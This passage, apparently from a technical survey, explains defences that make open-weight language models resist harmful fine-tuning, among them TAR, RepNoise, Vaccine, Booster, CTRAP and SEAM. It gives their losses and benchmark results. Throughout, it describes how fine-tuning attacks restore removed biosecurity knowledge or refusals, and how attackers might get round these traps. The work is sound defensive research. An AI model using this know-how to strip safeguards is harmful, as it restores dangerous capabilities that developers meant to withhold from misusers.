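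TAR's refusal version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss for training a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Here the better reply y⁺ is a refusal and the worse one y⁻ is harmful:

$$L_{TR}(\theta_k)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y^+\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\theta_k}(y^-\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on harmful replies, which gives the weights θ_k. The reference probabilities p_ref come from the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low if the attacked copy has shifted more towards the refusal than towards the harmful reply, compared with the original model.

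The DPO loss can be low even while the attacker makes progress. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply a log-probability of −80 and a refusal −30, and the attacked copy gives the harmful reply −70 and the refusal −10. The attacker's loss on the harmful reply has fallen from 80 to 70. But the refusal's log-probability has risen by 20 and the harmful reply's by only 10, so with β at 0.1 the DPO loss has also fallen, from 0.69 to 0.31. The defender needs the refusal to stay more likely than the harmful reply, which can happen even as the attacker's loss falls.

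By the end of TAR's 100 rounds of refusal training, the attacked copies preferred the refusal in nearly every pair, at every step of the simulated attacks. TAR did much worse against real attacks. Averaged over five of them, the TAR model answered 63.9% of harmful test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any attack, the TAR model answered 31.4% and the ordinary model 14.7%. The test attacks used different data from the simulated ones and lasted longer, which probably explains some of the difference between simulated and real results. The loss also compares only two prepared replies, so a model can prefer the refusal to that harmful reply and still write a different harmful one.

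Whether a defence should raise or lower entropy depends on the attack. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so an attacker who uses it needs those answers to vary. *Token Buncher* (2025) defends against harmful reinforcement learning by making the model's replies to harmful requests more predictable, the opposite of what TAR does for dangerous knowledge.

### What a flat loss doesn't prove

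A model can have a high, flat loss and still have the knowledge. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.28 and each of three wrong answers 0.24, the entropy is 99.8% of the maximum, yet a tester who always picks the most likely option will get the right answer every time. Something like this may have happened to Max Entropy in chemical security, where the model scored 50.0% before any attack, slightly above the undefended model. Or the training may have made predictions uniform on the forget texts but not on the exam questions, which are worded differently.

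Ignorance doesn't normally produce high entropy either. Yuan and colleagues trained a language model on questions about invented authors, leaving some questions out. When asked about the missing material, the model made up plausible answers, and GPT-4o judged 74% of its replies to be hallucinations. A model that lacks a fact may be confidently wrong about it, so near-maximal entropy on one subject suggests that someone trained the model to produce it. More generally, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that methods said to unlearn information often leave it easy to recover.

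The loss curve also describes only the path that one attack takes through the weights. An attack with another dataset or training method takes a different path, where the loss may fall quickly. Tamirisa and colleagues found such a path in an earlier version of TAR. Its simulations didn't include attacks that train on harmless and dangerous text in turn, and these attacks brought biosecurity accuracy back to 58.7% on average. After the researchers added a 64-step version to the simulations, the same attacks reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 test attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

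## How is the protected model kept useful, and what does protection cost?

The tamper-resistance loss has to be paired with a retain loss, which is meant to rule out models that resist every attack because they produce only noise. Tamirisa and colleagues' adaptation of *SOPHON* accidentally came close to being such a model. After fine-tuning attacks, it averaged 28.3% on the biosecurity questions, compared with 35.2% for TAR, and a lower score means better protection. But even before any attack, it scored only 27.2% on general knowledge, barely better than guessing.

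### TAR's retain loss

TAR calculates its retain loss on harmless text, using the weights from before the simulated attack:

$$L_{retain}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{retain}}\Big[L_{LM}(\theta,x)+\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{ref}(x)\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the squared distance between the model's current hidden states and those of a fixed reference model on the same text. The reference is the model after the initial safeguard and before the first round of adversarial training.

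Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and training moves it from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.1, 1.8). The penalty is 0.1² + (−0.2)² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both numbers had moved twice as far, the penalty would be 0.20, so it is much higher for one large shift than for several small ones.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token at each position, so it is a weaker constraint than a loss that keeps the model's whole prediction close to the reference model's. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists two retain losses of the stricter kind, one based on the squared difference between log-probabilities and the other on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

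Hidden states can change even when the outputs match perfectly. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of the two numbers for a certain passage. Moving the state from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.5, 1.5) then leaves the output unchanged, so an output-matching loss stays at zero, while the squared distance is 0.5. The move erases the difference between the two numbers, which the model may need for a passage outside the retain data. Matching outputs would be enough if the retain data covered everything people might ask, but it is only a small sample, so there is a case for preserving the hidden states too. The drawback is that the distance term also penalises harmless rearrangements, which leaves training less room to find weights that resist attack.

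Tamirisa and colleagues report that the distance term kept general ability high. Their tables don't include a version of TAR trained without that term, so it is unclear how much the term contributes beyond cross-entropy.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method from Li and colleagues' WMDP paper, has a similar retain term. Its full loss, as *Beyond Forgetting* gives it, is

$$L_{RMU}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{ref}(x)\rVert_2^2$$

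where u is a random direction, c sets how far to push the hidden states on dangerous text, and α is the weight of the retain term. RMU has no cross-entropy term. It also measures both distances at a single chosen layer, though training can change earlier layers as well, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. Circuit breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, also work on hidden states. They push the states produced by harmful requests until they are at right angles to the original ones.

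### Why the two losses conflict

In principle, TAR could satisfy both losses completely and produce a model that is fully useful until someone tampers with it. But both losses act on the same weights, so the best change for one may be bad for the other.

For a small step of size η, the retain loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{retain}\approx-\eta\big(\lambda_{TR}\;g_{TR}\cdot g_{retain}+\lambda_{retain}\lVert g_{retain}\rVert^2\big)$$

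where g_TR and g_retain are the gradients of the two losses. If their dot product is negative, a step that lowers one loss tends to raise the other. Say both gradients have length 1, their dot product is −0.5 and λ_retain is 1. With λ_TR at 1, the retain loss still falls, by 0.5η. With λ_TR at 4, the value Tamirisa and colleagues use for biosecurity, it rises by η. (TAR's optimiser rescales the gradients, so the real changes would differ.)

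Protection and usefulness conflict most when dangerous and harmless texts depend on the same features in the model. A passage about growing a pathogen and one about making a vaccine share a lot of vocabulary and biology, so weights that help predict one help predict the other. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise notes that unlearning methods that raise the loss on the forget set work best when the two kinds of text produce clearly different gradients. The paper also criticises RMU and similar methods for disturbing hidden states without regard to which features carry the unwanted knowledge.

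For TAR's biosecurity data, Tamirisa and colleagues took biology text from a large public collection and had a language model label each passage as cell biology or not. The 7,558 cell-biology passages went into the forget set and the other 42,426 into the retain set. Because this divides the text by topic, and most cell biology has nothing to do with weapons, some overlap between the knowledge to be removed and harmless knowledge was unavoidable.

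### Results for dangerous knowledge

The table compares TAR with RMU and with LLMU, an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set. All versions start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Forget accuracy is the score on the WMDP questions for the restricted domain. The figures after attack are averages over all the test attacks.

| Domain | Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack |
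|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biosecurity | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | No defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemical security | LLMU | 67.0% | 30.1% | 44.3% |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
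| Cybersecurity | No defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | LLMU | 66.1% | 27.6% | 41.3% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

Before an attack, the three methods hide the knowledge about equally well. RMU and LLMU lower retain accuracy by at most 2.1 points, while TAR lowers it by 12.6 points in biosecurity, 11.7 in chemical security and 7.5 in cybersecurity. In return, TAR resists fine-tuning better in biosecurity, where the attack brings the RMU model most of the way back to the undefended score but the TAR model recovers much less on average (last column).

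Guessing scores 25%, so it helps to measure both effects from there. In biosecurity, TAR removes 30% of the model's advantage over guessing on general knowledge, and denies the average attacker 78% of the undefended model's advantage over guessing on the dangerous questions. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the knowledge is and who else offers a model that has it. The much less capable Zephyr-7B scored 58.5% on the whole of MMLU before unlearning, so an honest user with no interest in biosecurity might well prefer an older model without protection.

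Retain accuracy probably understates the loss. Tamirisa and colleagues measure it on MMLU but exclude subjects related to the restricted domain, where one would expect the largest drop in accuracy. The 12.6-point loss is therefore in subjects that have little to do with biosecurity.

In biosecurity, hardly any of the individual attack scores that Tamirisa and colleagues report are near the 35% average. Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the model between 24% and 30%, close to guessing. The other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%, and the strongest nearly restored the undefended model's 70.5%. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best result, so 68% is a more realistic estimate of what a determined person would get. TAR resisted attack better in the other two domains, where no attack raised the score above 38% in chemical security or 36% in cybersecurity. But the undefended model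 had less knowledge of those subjects to begin with, so there was less to recover.

### Results for refusal

For refusal, Tamirisa and colleagues measure usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10. The table covers the three versions based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Model | MT-Bench before attack | Attack success before attack | Attack success after attack |
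|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

(The paper's main text gives 61.7% for TAR after attack, but both of its tables have 63.9%.)

The TAR model answered more harmful requests before any attack, and it also became noticeably worse at conversation. Its conversation score fell by 1.8 points on a ten-point scale, to 6.3, even though Tamirisa and colleagues gave it another 100 steps of ordinary training on harmless instructions to restore some of its usefulness. They argue that its abilities are largely intact because 6.3 is still above the scores of some fairly capable open-weight models. But a drop of that size is a lot for a developer to accept, and they leave a fuller study of the effect on capabilities to later work.

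They also say that the success rate before an attack was not a priority. That makes sense for an experiment on tampering, but a developer deciding whether to release the model would also have to consider everyone who uses it unchanged. Let q be the share of harmful requests that go to tampered copies. Taking the table's figures at face value, the overall success rate is 14.7 + 57.8q percent for the ordinary model and 31.4 + 32.5q percent for TAR. TAR's rate is lower only if q is above about 0.66, meaning that roughly two thirds of harmful requests would have to go to models that somebody had already fine-tuned. This is a crude estimate, since five attacks and one list of test requests can't represent all misuse, but it shows that TAR's refusal version could easily do more harm than good.

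Circuit breakers, by contrast, kept the model almost as good at conversation as before and reduced the initial attack success rate to 1.4%, but after fine-tuning the model was the least safe of the three. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining tamper-resistance training with a strong initial safeguard of this kind. They did not test the combination, and TAR's adversarial training might well undo some of the circuit breakers' effect.

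### Choosing how much protection to buy

The developer can adjust the balance between protection and usefulness by changing λ_TR, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. Tamirisa and colleagues tried two values in biosecurity, keeping the weight on the retain loss at 1.

| Version | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
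| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

A weight of 1 provides most of the protection. It lowers the model's general knowledge by 4.8 points and its average accuracy after an attack by 30.6 points. Raising the weight to 4 lowers general knowledge by another 7.8 points, but accuracy after an attack by only 4.7 more. Tamirisa and colleagues chose the higher weight for their main results, which suits a paper about tamper resistance. A developer who also cared about ordinary users might reasonably choose the lower one. Only two weights were tested, so these results don't show which weight would be the best compromise, or whether the higher one helps against the strongest attacks.

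The initial safeguard, random mapping, lowers retain accuracy on its own. Without any adversarial training, it left retain accuracy at 59.7%, compared with 62.5% for the finished model with λ_TR at 1. At this lower weight, adversarial training seems to have repaired some of the damage. The distance term probably didn't cause the improvement, since it pulls the hidden states back towards the already damaged reference model. Cross-entropy on harmless text is a more likely explanation. At the higher weight, the same training lowered retain accuracy by a further 5 points.

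### What happens when honest people fine-tune the model

People download open-weight models largely to adapt them, so a protected model should still be able to learn harmless subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues tested this by training two TAR models on economics texts and giving them MMLU's high-school economics questions.

| Model | Economics before | Economics after | Forget accuracy before | Forget accuracy after |
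|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR for biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| TAR for chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

Both models improved at economics without regaining much dangerous knowledge. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because economics has little in common with either restricted subject. The comparison also lacks the undefended model's economics score, so some of the five-point gain may be knowledge that the model lost during TAR's protection training and then recovered. Other harmless data can weaken the defence more. In their study of durable safeguards, Qi and colleagues found that training on TAR's own retain set brought back much of the biosecurity knowledge.

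Fine-tuning on text from the restricted domain is a much bigger problem for honest users. When TAR keeps forget accuracy low during an attack, retain accuracy also ends up low, so the attacked model loses much of its general ability along with access to the dangerous knowledge. In preliminary experiments with many of the other defences, general ability stayed high after an attack. The loss under TAR is consistent with its training objective, because nothing in the retain loss protects the attacked copy.

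Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because a defender has no duty to keep an attacker's model working. That is a sound argument about attackers, but the forget scores become harder to interpret. A score of 25% after an attack could come from a model that is still fluent but knows nothing about biosecurity, or from one that can no longer answer any questions.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover honest users. Anyone who fine-tunes a TAR model has to keep forget-set material out of their data, or the model may perform poorly. For the biosecurity version, that material includes ordinary cell biology. A hospital laboratory could therefore impair the model by innocently training it on its own research papers, and might not find out why. Biologists are the most likely to run into this problem, and they would also have the most legitimate use for a model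 that is good at biology.

Benchmarks can miss other side effects. Qi and colleagues tested the second public release of the biosecurity model on a wider range of tasks than the original paper had and found a notable drop in usefulness. The model also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused. A retain loss preserves only the behaviors its data cover, so it does little to preserve refusals if the data contain few of them.

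### Dangerous text in the retain data

The retain data in the first release of TAR were flawed. Besides harmless biology, they included a public collection of instructions and answers, which Tamirisa and colleagues later found contained a significant amount of forget-set content. The retain loss had therefore been training the model to predict some of the same material that the rest of the method was meant to make inaccessible.

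The standard test didn't reveal this. It presents each WMDP question as plain text and compares the model's probabilities for the letters A to D. The first release scored about as well as guessing. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the format that Llama-3 uses for conversations. The model then tended to reply in sentences, so GPT-4o or human readers determined which option the model had chosen. Accuracy rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. The contaminated collection consisted of instructions and answers, which probably explains why the knowledge had survived in conversations but not in plain text.

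Tamirisa and colleagues removed the dangerous content from the collection and trained new models with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the second release no longer scores higher in the conversation format, but found that it had become much too sensitive to harmless biology questions. The cleaning may have removed legitimate biology along with the dangerous text, though this is a guess. Harmless text close to a restricted subject is the hardest kind to screen, and without it the retain loss does little to preserve the model's legitimate knowledge of that subject.

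## What other defences resist harmful fine-tuning?

TAR runs 64 simulated attack steps for every update and noticeably reduces the model's general ability. Most of the alternatives are simpler. Each assumes something about the attacker's training, for example that it will change the model's weights only slightly or that its first step is predictable, and usually fails when that assumption is wrong.

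### Defences that need control of the later training

Many published defences can't protect released weights, because they act during or after the customer's fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that such methods assume central control over fine-tuning, which only the provider of a hosted service has.

Elastic weight consolidation is a typical example. It adds a penalty to the customer's training loss:

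$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here θ* stands for the weights after safety training, and Fᵢ estimates how much weight i matters for what the model learned in that training. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) tested it on Llama-2-7B. The attack success rate stayed at 50.6% whatever share of the customer's examples was harmful. But accuracy on the customer's own task fell from 88.6% when none of the examples were harmful to 80.6% when a fifth were.

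Anyone who trains downloaded weights can leave the penalty out. They can also skip Lisa, another method that acts during fine-tuning; Safe LoRA, which repairs the model afterwards; and the training-time measures described earlier, such as mixing refusals into the customer's data.

The methods in the rest of this section are applied before release, so developers can use them on open-weight models. However, several were designed for hosted services and tested against customers whose data were mostly harmless.

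### Surviving small disturbances

One family of defences assumes that fine-tuning will disturb the model only slightly, and trains it to stay safe under any small disturbance. Zloczower and colleagues write the shared objective as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ L_{align}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

L_align is the loss on refusals and ordinary tasks, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks alone. Δ is a set of small disturbances to the weights or, with a slight abuse of notation, to the hidden states.

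Vaccine disturbs the hidden states. It is based on the observation that fine-tuning a model on partly harmful data changes the hidden states it computes for the examples used in safety training, and that the change grows with the share of harmful data. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for an input x shifts by ΔWx. Huang and colleagues call this shift harmful embedding drift and regard it as the cause of the lost refusals, although their measurements show only that the two increase together.

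Vaccine adds artificial drift during safety training. Each update needs two passes through the model. In the first, the program calculates how the safety loss L depends on the hidden states e at every layer, and from that the most damaging disturbance of a given total size ρ:

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\lVert\nabla L(e_1,\dots,e_L)\rVert}$$

If the whole gradient were (3, 4) and ρ were 2, the disturbance would be (1.2, 1.6). In the second pass, the program adds the disturbance to the hidden states, recalculates the loss and updates the weights to lower it. The extra pass doubles the time safety training takes but uses hardly any more memory.

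Huang and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, with varying shares of harmful examples mixed in. The table gives attack success rates after fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% |
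| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% |

Vaccine's advantage peaked at 9.8 points and shrank to 3.4 when a fifth of the data was harmful. Huang and colleagues reply that a provider's screening would probably catch such data. That is fair for a hosted service, but someone with downloaded weights can train on nothing but harmful examples. More training data also weakened the protection. With the harmful share held at 5%, the attack success rate rose from 41.4% after 500 examples to 55.4% after 2,500. The model was never very safe, answering over 40% of harmful requests even after harmless fine-tuning.

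The direction of the disturbance seems to matter. With a large calculated disturbance, the attack success rate was 44.2%, and accuracy on the customer's task was 89.0%. Random noise strong enough to reduce that accuracy to 69.6% still left the success rate at 53.6%.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, found that disturbing every layer is counterproductive. In their setting, the attack success rate was 14.6% when they disturbed roughly the first 20 layers and 23.75% when they disturbed all 32. Their method, T-Vaccine, measures how strongly the loss on harmful examples depends on each layer's hidden states. At each step it picks a few layers at random, favouring those with the strongest dependence, and freezes the rest. It used 31.5% less memory than Vaccine, enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes. The method's developers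 report that it reduced harmfulness by up to 8.2% against Vaccine, 4.3% against TAR and 11.3% against RepNoise, but these are their best cases.

Safety training can also be uneven across examples. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful. They called a safety example vulnerable if the model's reply to it changed from safe to harmful at any point. Many of the same examples were vulnerable across different tasks and proportions of harmful data, and the loss on them was more sensitive to changes in the weights. Vulnerable examples are a minority of the safety data, so they have little influence on ordinary training, which minimises the average loss.

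Their method, VAA, divides the safety data into vulnerable and other examples and concentrates on whichever group is doing worse. Group i has the objective

$$f_i(\theta)=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta)+\lambda\,\ell_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$$

where ℓᵢ is the group's ordinary loss and εᵢ is a small weight change in the direction that raises it fastest. Training begins with λ at 0 and ends with it at 1, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under disturbance. The probability qᵢ of drawing the next batch from group i changes in proportion to exp(η_q fᵢ), where η_q sets how fast the sampling adapts. If two groups start out equally likely and have objectives of 1 and 2, then with η_q at 1 their new probabilities are 27% and 73%. Chen and colleagues report less harmfulness than earlier defences on four fine-tuning tasks. VAA spreads protection more evenly over the safety data, but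 it still protects only against weight changes of limited size.

Sharpness-aware unlearning applies the same principle to restricting a model's knowledge. It requires the unlearning objective to hold after any small change to the weights, which favours flat regions of the loss over sharp dips.

LoX aims for a flatter region without any further training. It takes the weight change that safety training produced, keeps its strongest directions, and adds an extra portion of them. In outline,

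$$\theta_{LoX}=\theta_{aligned}+\alpha\,P(\theta_{aligned}-\theta_{base})$$

where P keeps only the strongest directions and α sets the size of the addition. The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues give some reason for doubt, since they found that such directions matter for learning in general as well as for safety. LoX may therefore be amplifying more than refusal.

All five methods have the same limit. They protect a neighbourhood of the released weights, and after release nothing keeps the attacker inside it.

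### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise assumes that fine-tuning can restore harmful behaviour quickly because useful features for it already exist inside the model. It therefore tries to destroy those features, so that the attacker's gradients have little to work with. Zloczower and colleagues summarise this kind of loss as

$$L=L_{align}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R(\theta)$$

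L_h is the cross-entropy on harmful answers, which the minus sign pushes up, and R measures how far the hidden states on harmful text differ from random noise. For R, RepNoise uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections of vectors:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(h,h')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h,z)]$$

Here h and h′ are hidden states for different harmful texts, z and z′ are noise samples, and the function k scores how similar two vectors are. The result is zero if hidden states resemble noise samples exactly as much as they resemble each other.

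Unlike RMU and TAR's random mapping, RepNoise has no fixed target for any one text, so a collection of hidden states can look like noise even if each one still identifies its text. Randomly chosen code words, for example, look random as a set, but anyone who learns the code can read them. A low discrepancy between the hidden states and noise therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone, and fine-tuning might teach later layers to decode it.

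In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested how well RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning restrict a model's knowledge. They retrained protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recover biosecurity knowledge, using five step sizes, and stopped each attack once accuracy on the WMDP questions passed 60%.

| Version | Accuracy before attack | Smallest step size | Steps to pass 60% at the four larger step sizes |
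|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 to 30 |
| NPO, an ordinary unlearning method | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 40 to 66 |
| NPO with sharpness-aware training | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 43 to 73 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30 to 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 to 126 |

At the smallest step size, every defence slowed the attacker considerably. At larger step sizes, RepNoise made the attack take 10 to 23 steps longer than it did on the undefended model. Adding sharpness-aware training to NPO made almost no difference. TAR did best, but its protection was gone within about 126 steps. These figures come from researchers presenting a rival defence, though they also tried to vary the attack fairly. They report that TAR and RepNoise failed in the same way when the attacker wanted harmful answers instead of biosecurity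 knowledge.

### Looking one step ahead

Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack, as TAR does, but only a single step of it:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla L_h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert}$$

Booster and CTRAP both simulate a step of length α in the direction that lowers the harmful loss L_h fastest, which gives the parameters θ′. Booster trains the model so that this step lowers L_h only slightly, while CTRAP trains it so that the step breaks the model.

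Booster minimises

$$L_{align}(\theta)+\lambda\big[L_h(\theta)-L_h(\theta')\big]$$

The term in brackets is the amount by which one attack step lowers the harmful loss. If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4λ. To first order, the bracketed term equals α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster steers the model towards weights where the harmful loss is locally flat. It doesn't require that loss to be high.

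A flat spot in the harmful loss can be very small. If the loss is shaped like the top of a hill, −x²/2, and the released weights are almost at the summit, the gradient is close to zero and the first step barely reduces the loss. But with a step size of 0.1, each step increases the distance from the summit by 10%, so a starting distance of 0.001 grows to 13.8 after 100 steps, by which time the loss is falling steeply. TAR guards against this by scoring the model at many points along a longer attack, while Booster's penalty constrains only the first step.

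CTRAP instead minimises

$$L_{align}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p_{\theta'}(e\mid x)\big]$$

where x is ordinary dialogue and e is a fixed error token. The released model should converse normally, but a copy that has taken one harmful step should answer everyday messages with the error token. The weights θ and θ′ are close together, so the model's behaviour has to change very steeply in the harmful direction.

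The method relies on that steepness, which is also its likely weak point. The developer sets the trap along the direction of its own simulated step, so an attacker with different data may move in a direction where the model changes less. A harmless update that points partly the same way could also trigger some of the collapse. AntiDote, which simulates LoRA attacks, and PATCHER, which reuses one long attack, belong to the same family of defences.

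### Tying harmful progress to damage

SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning ruin the model without simulating an attack. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, calculate two gradients at the current weights, g_a for harmful examples and g_b for harmless ones, and train the weights so that these point in opposite directions. A step that lowers the harmful loss then raises the harmless one. The full objective is

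$$L=L_{ul}+\alpha L_{up}+\beta\,\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and its minimum is −1, when they point in exactly opposite directions. L_ul raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in the process. L_up is the cross-entropy on refusals of the same harmful prompts.

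Suppose both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8. The attacker takes a small step of size η against g_a, and the harmless loss L_b becomes

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_a=L_b(\theta)+0.8\,\eta$$

With η at 0.01, the harmless loss rises by about 0.008. This first-order estimate holds only near the released weights. As the attacker moves the weights further away, both gradients change, and nothing in the loss keeps them opposed. The rise also depends on the gradients' lengths, which the cosine doesn't measure. A model that already does well on harmless data may have a small harmless gradient. If its length were 0.1, the same step would raise the harmless loss by only about 0.0008.

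The trap is also incomplete because some direction lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed. With a cosine of −0.8, a step of size η in the best compromise direction lowers each loss by about 0.32η, so an attacker who also wants to preserve the model's abilities makes slower progress but isn't completely blocked. Wang and colleagues tried attacks whose loss included a term for harmless tasks and report that SEAM withstood them. They leave attacks designed specifically to avoid the trap to future work.

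Training with the cosine term would normally require second derivatives of the loss, which are far too expensive for a large model. SEAM estimates the products it needs from gradients at two nearby points:

$$H v\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is a direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the leading error in their estimate is proportional to ε, but if ε is too small, rounding errors dominate. They chose ε = 0.001. The cosine term roughly triples the training time, from 43.7 to 135.7 in the paper's units.

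SEAM had little effect on ordinary use of Llama-2-7B. The SEAM model averaged 50.8% accuracy on four general tests, compared with 51.6% for the original model. Fine-tuning for harmless tasks also still worked. After training on a sentiment task, the SEAM model scored 94.4% and the original 94.0%. On school maths problems, the SEAM model did slightly worse, scoring 17.3% against the original's 18.8%.

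In one test, Wang and colleagues built the defence with seven categories of harm, then used examples from the other categories in five attacks of increasing strength. Harmfulness is the average score a classifier gave the replies, and ability is average accuracy on the general tests.

| Attack | Original: harmfulness | Original: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
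| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The strong attacks destroyed much of the model's ability without making it harmful. The weakest, attack 1, is more worrying because it narrowly met Wang and colleagues' criterion for a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10% with ability still above 30%. Gentle attacks are the greater concern because an attacker who ruins the model can start again from the original download. In other tests, SEAM withstood gentle attacks, including some that used LoRA. When a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest harmless, the SEAM model's harmfulness was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the original model, and its ability was unchanged.

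Without the cosine term in the loss, attacks no longer reduced the model's ability, which is good evidence that the opposed gradients cause the collapse. When the refusal term was removed instead, the model scored close to chance on the general tests even before any attack.

Wang and colleagues also plotted gradients from one weight matrix in four versions of the model. In the original, the harmful and harmless gradients overlapped. RepNoise scattered the harmful gradients but didn't separate them from the harmless ones. Booster separated the two groups better, which may explain why it copes with small amounts of harmful data, since the average gradient then stays close to the harmless direction. Only SEAM made the two groups point in opposing directions. The plot leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most, because the two groups differ there in every version. It is therefore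 more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it.

SDD tries to create a similar link through its training data alone. The developer trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, using ordinary cross-entropy:

$$L_{SDD}=-\log p_\theta(y_{irrelevant}\mid x_{harmful})$$

SDD trains a model to give irrelevant replies to harmful requests, so a request for help with a burglary might get a paragraph about gardening. It is easy to apply because it needs neither a simulated attack nor second derivatives. The idea is that an attacker who trains the model to answer such requests will also damage its ability to follow instructions. But the loss does not guarantee this damage. Fine-tuning could instead teach the model to give relevant answers again, which would help the attacker. An irrelevant reply is also less useful than a refusal to someone whose innocent question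 resembles a harmful one. SDD became less effective in the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, as did Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster and CTRAP.

### Making training too slow

A more drastic option is to make the weights hard to train on anything. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (2025), Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues proposed a lock that makes learning so slow and unstable that no fine-tuning task can be expected to succeed. They compared such locks to digital rights management, which restricts the copying of films and music, and suggested that laws against circumventing those restrictions could be a model for AI.

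The lock relies on curvature. If a loss curves steeply in even one direction, large steps overshoot and training diverges, so the attacker has to take small steps in every direction. For example, if a loss has two weights and a curvature of 1 in both directions, a step size of 0.1 halves each weight's distance from its best value in about seven steps. If the defender raises the curvature in one direction to 10,000, the attacker needs a step size of 0.00001 to keep the same margin against divergence. Halving the distance in the other direction then takes about 69,000 steps.

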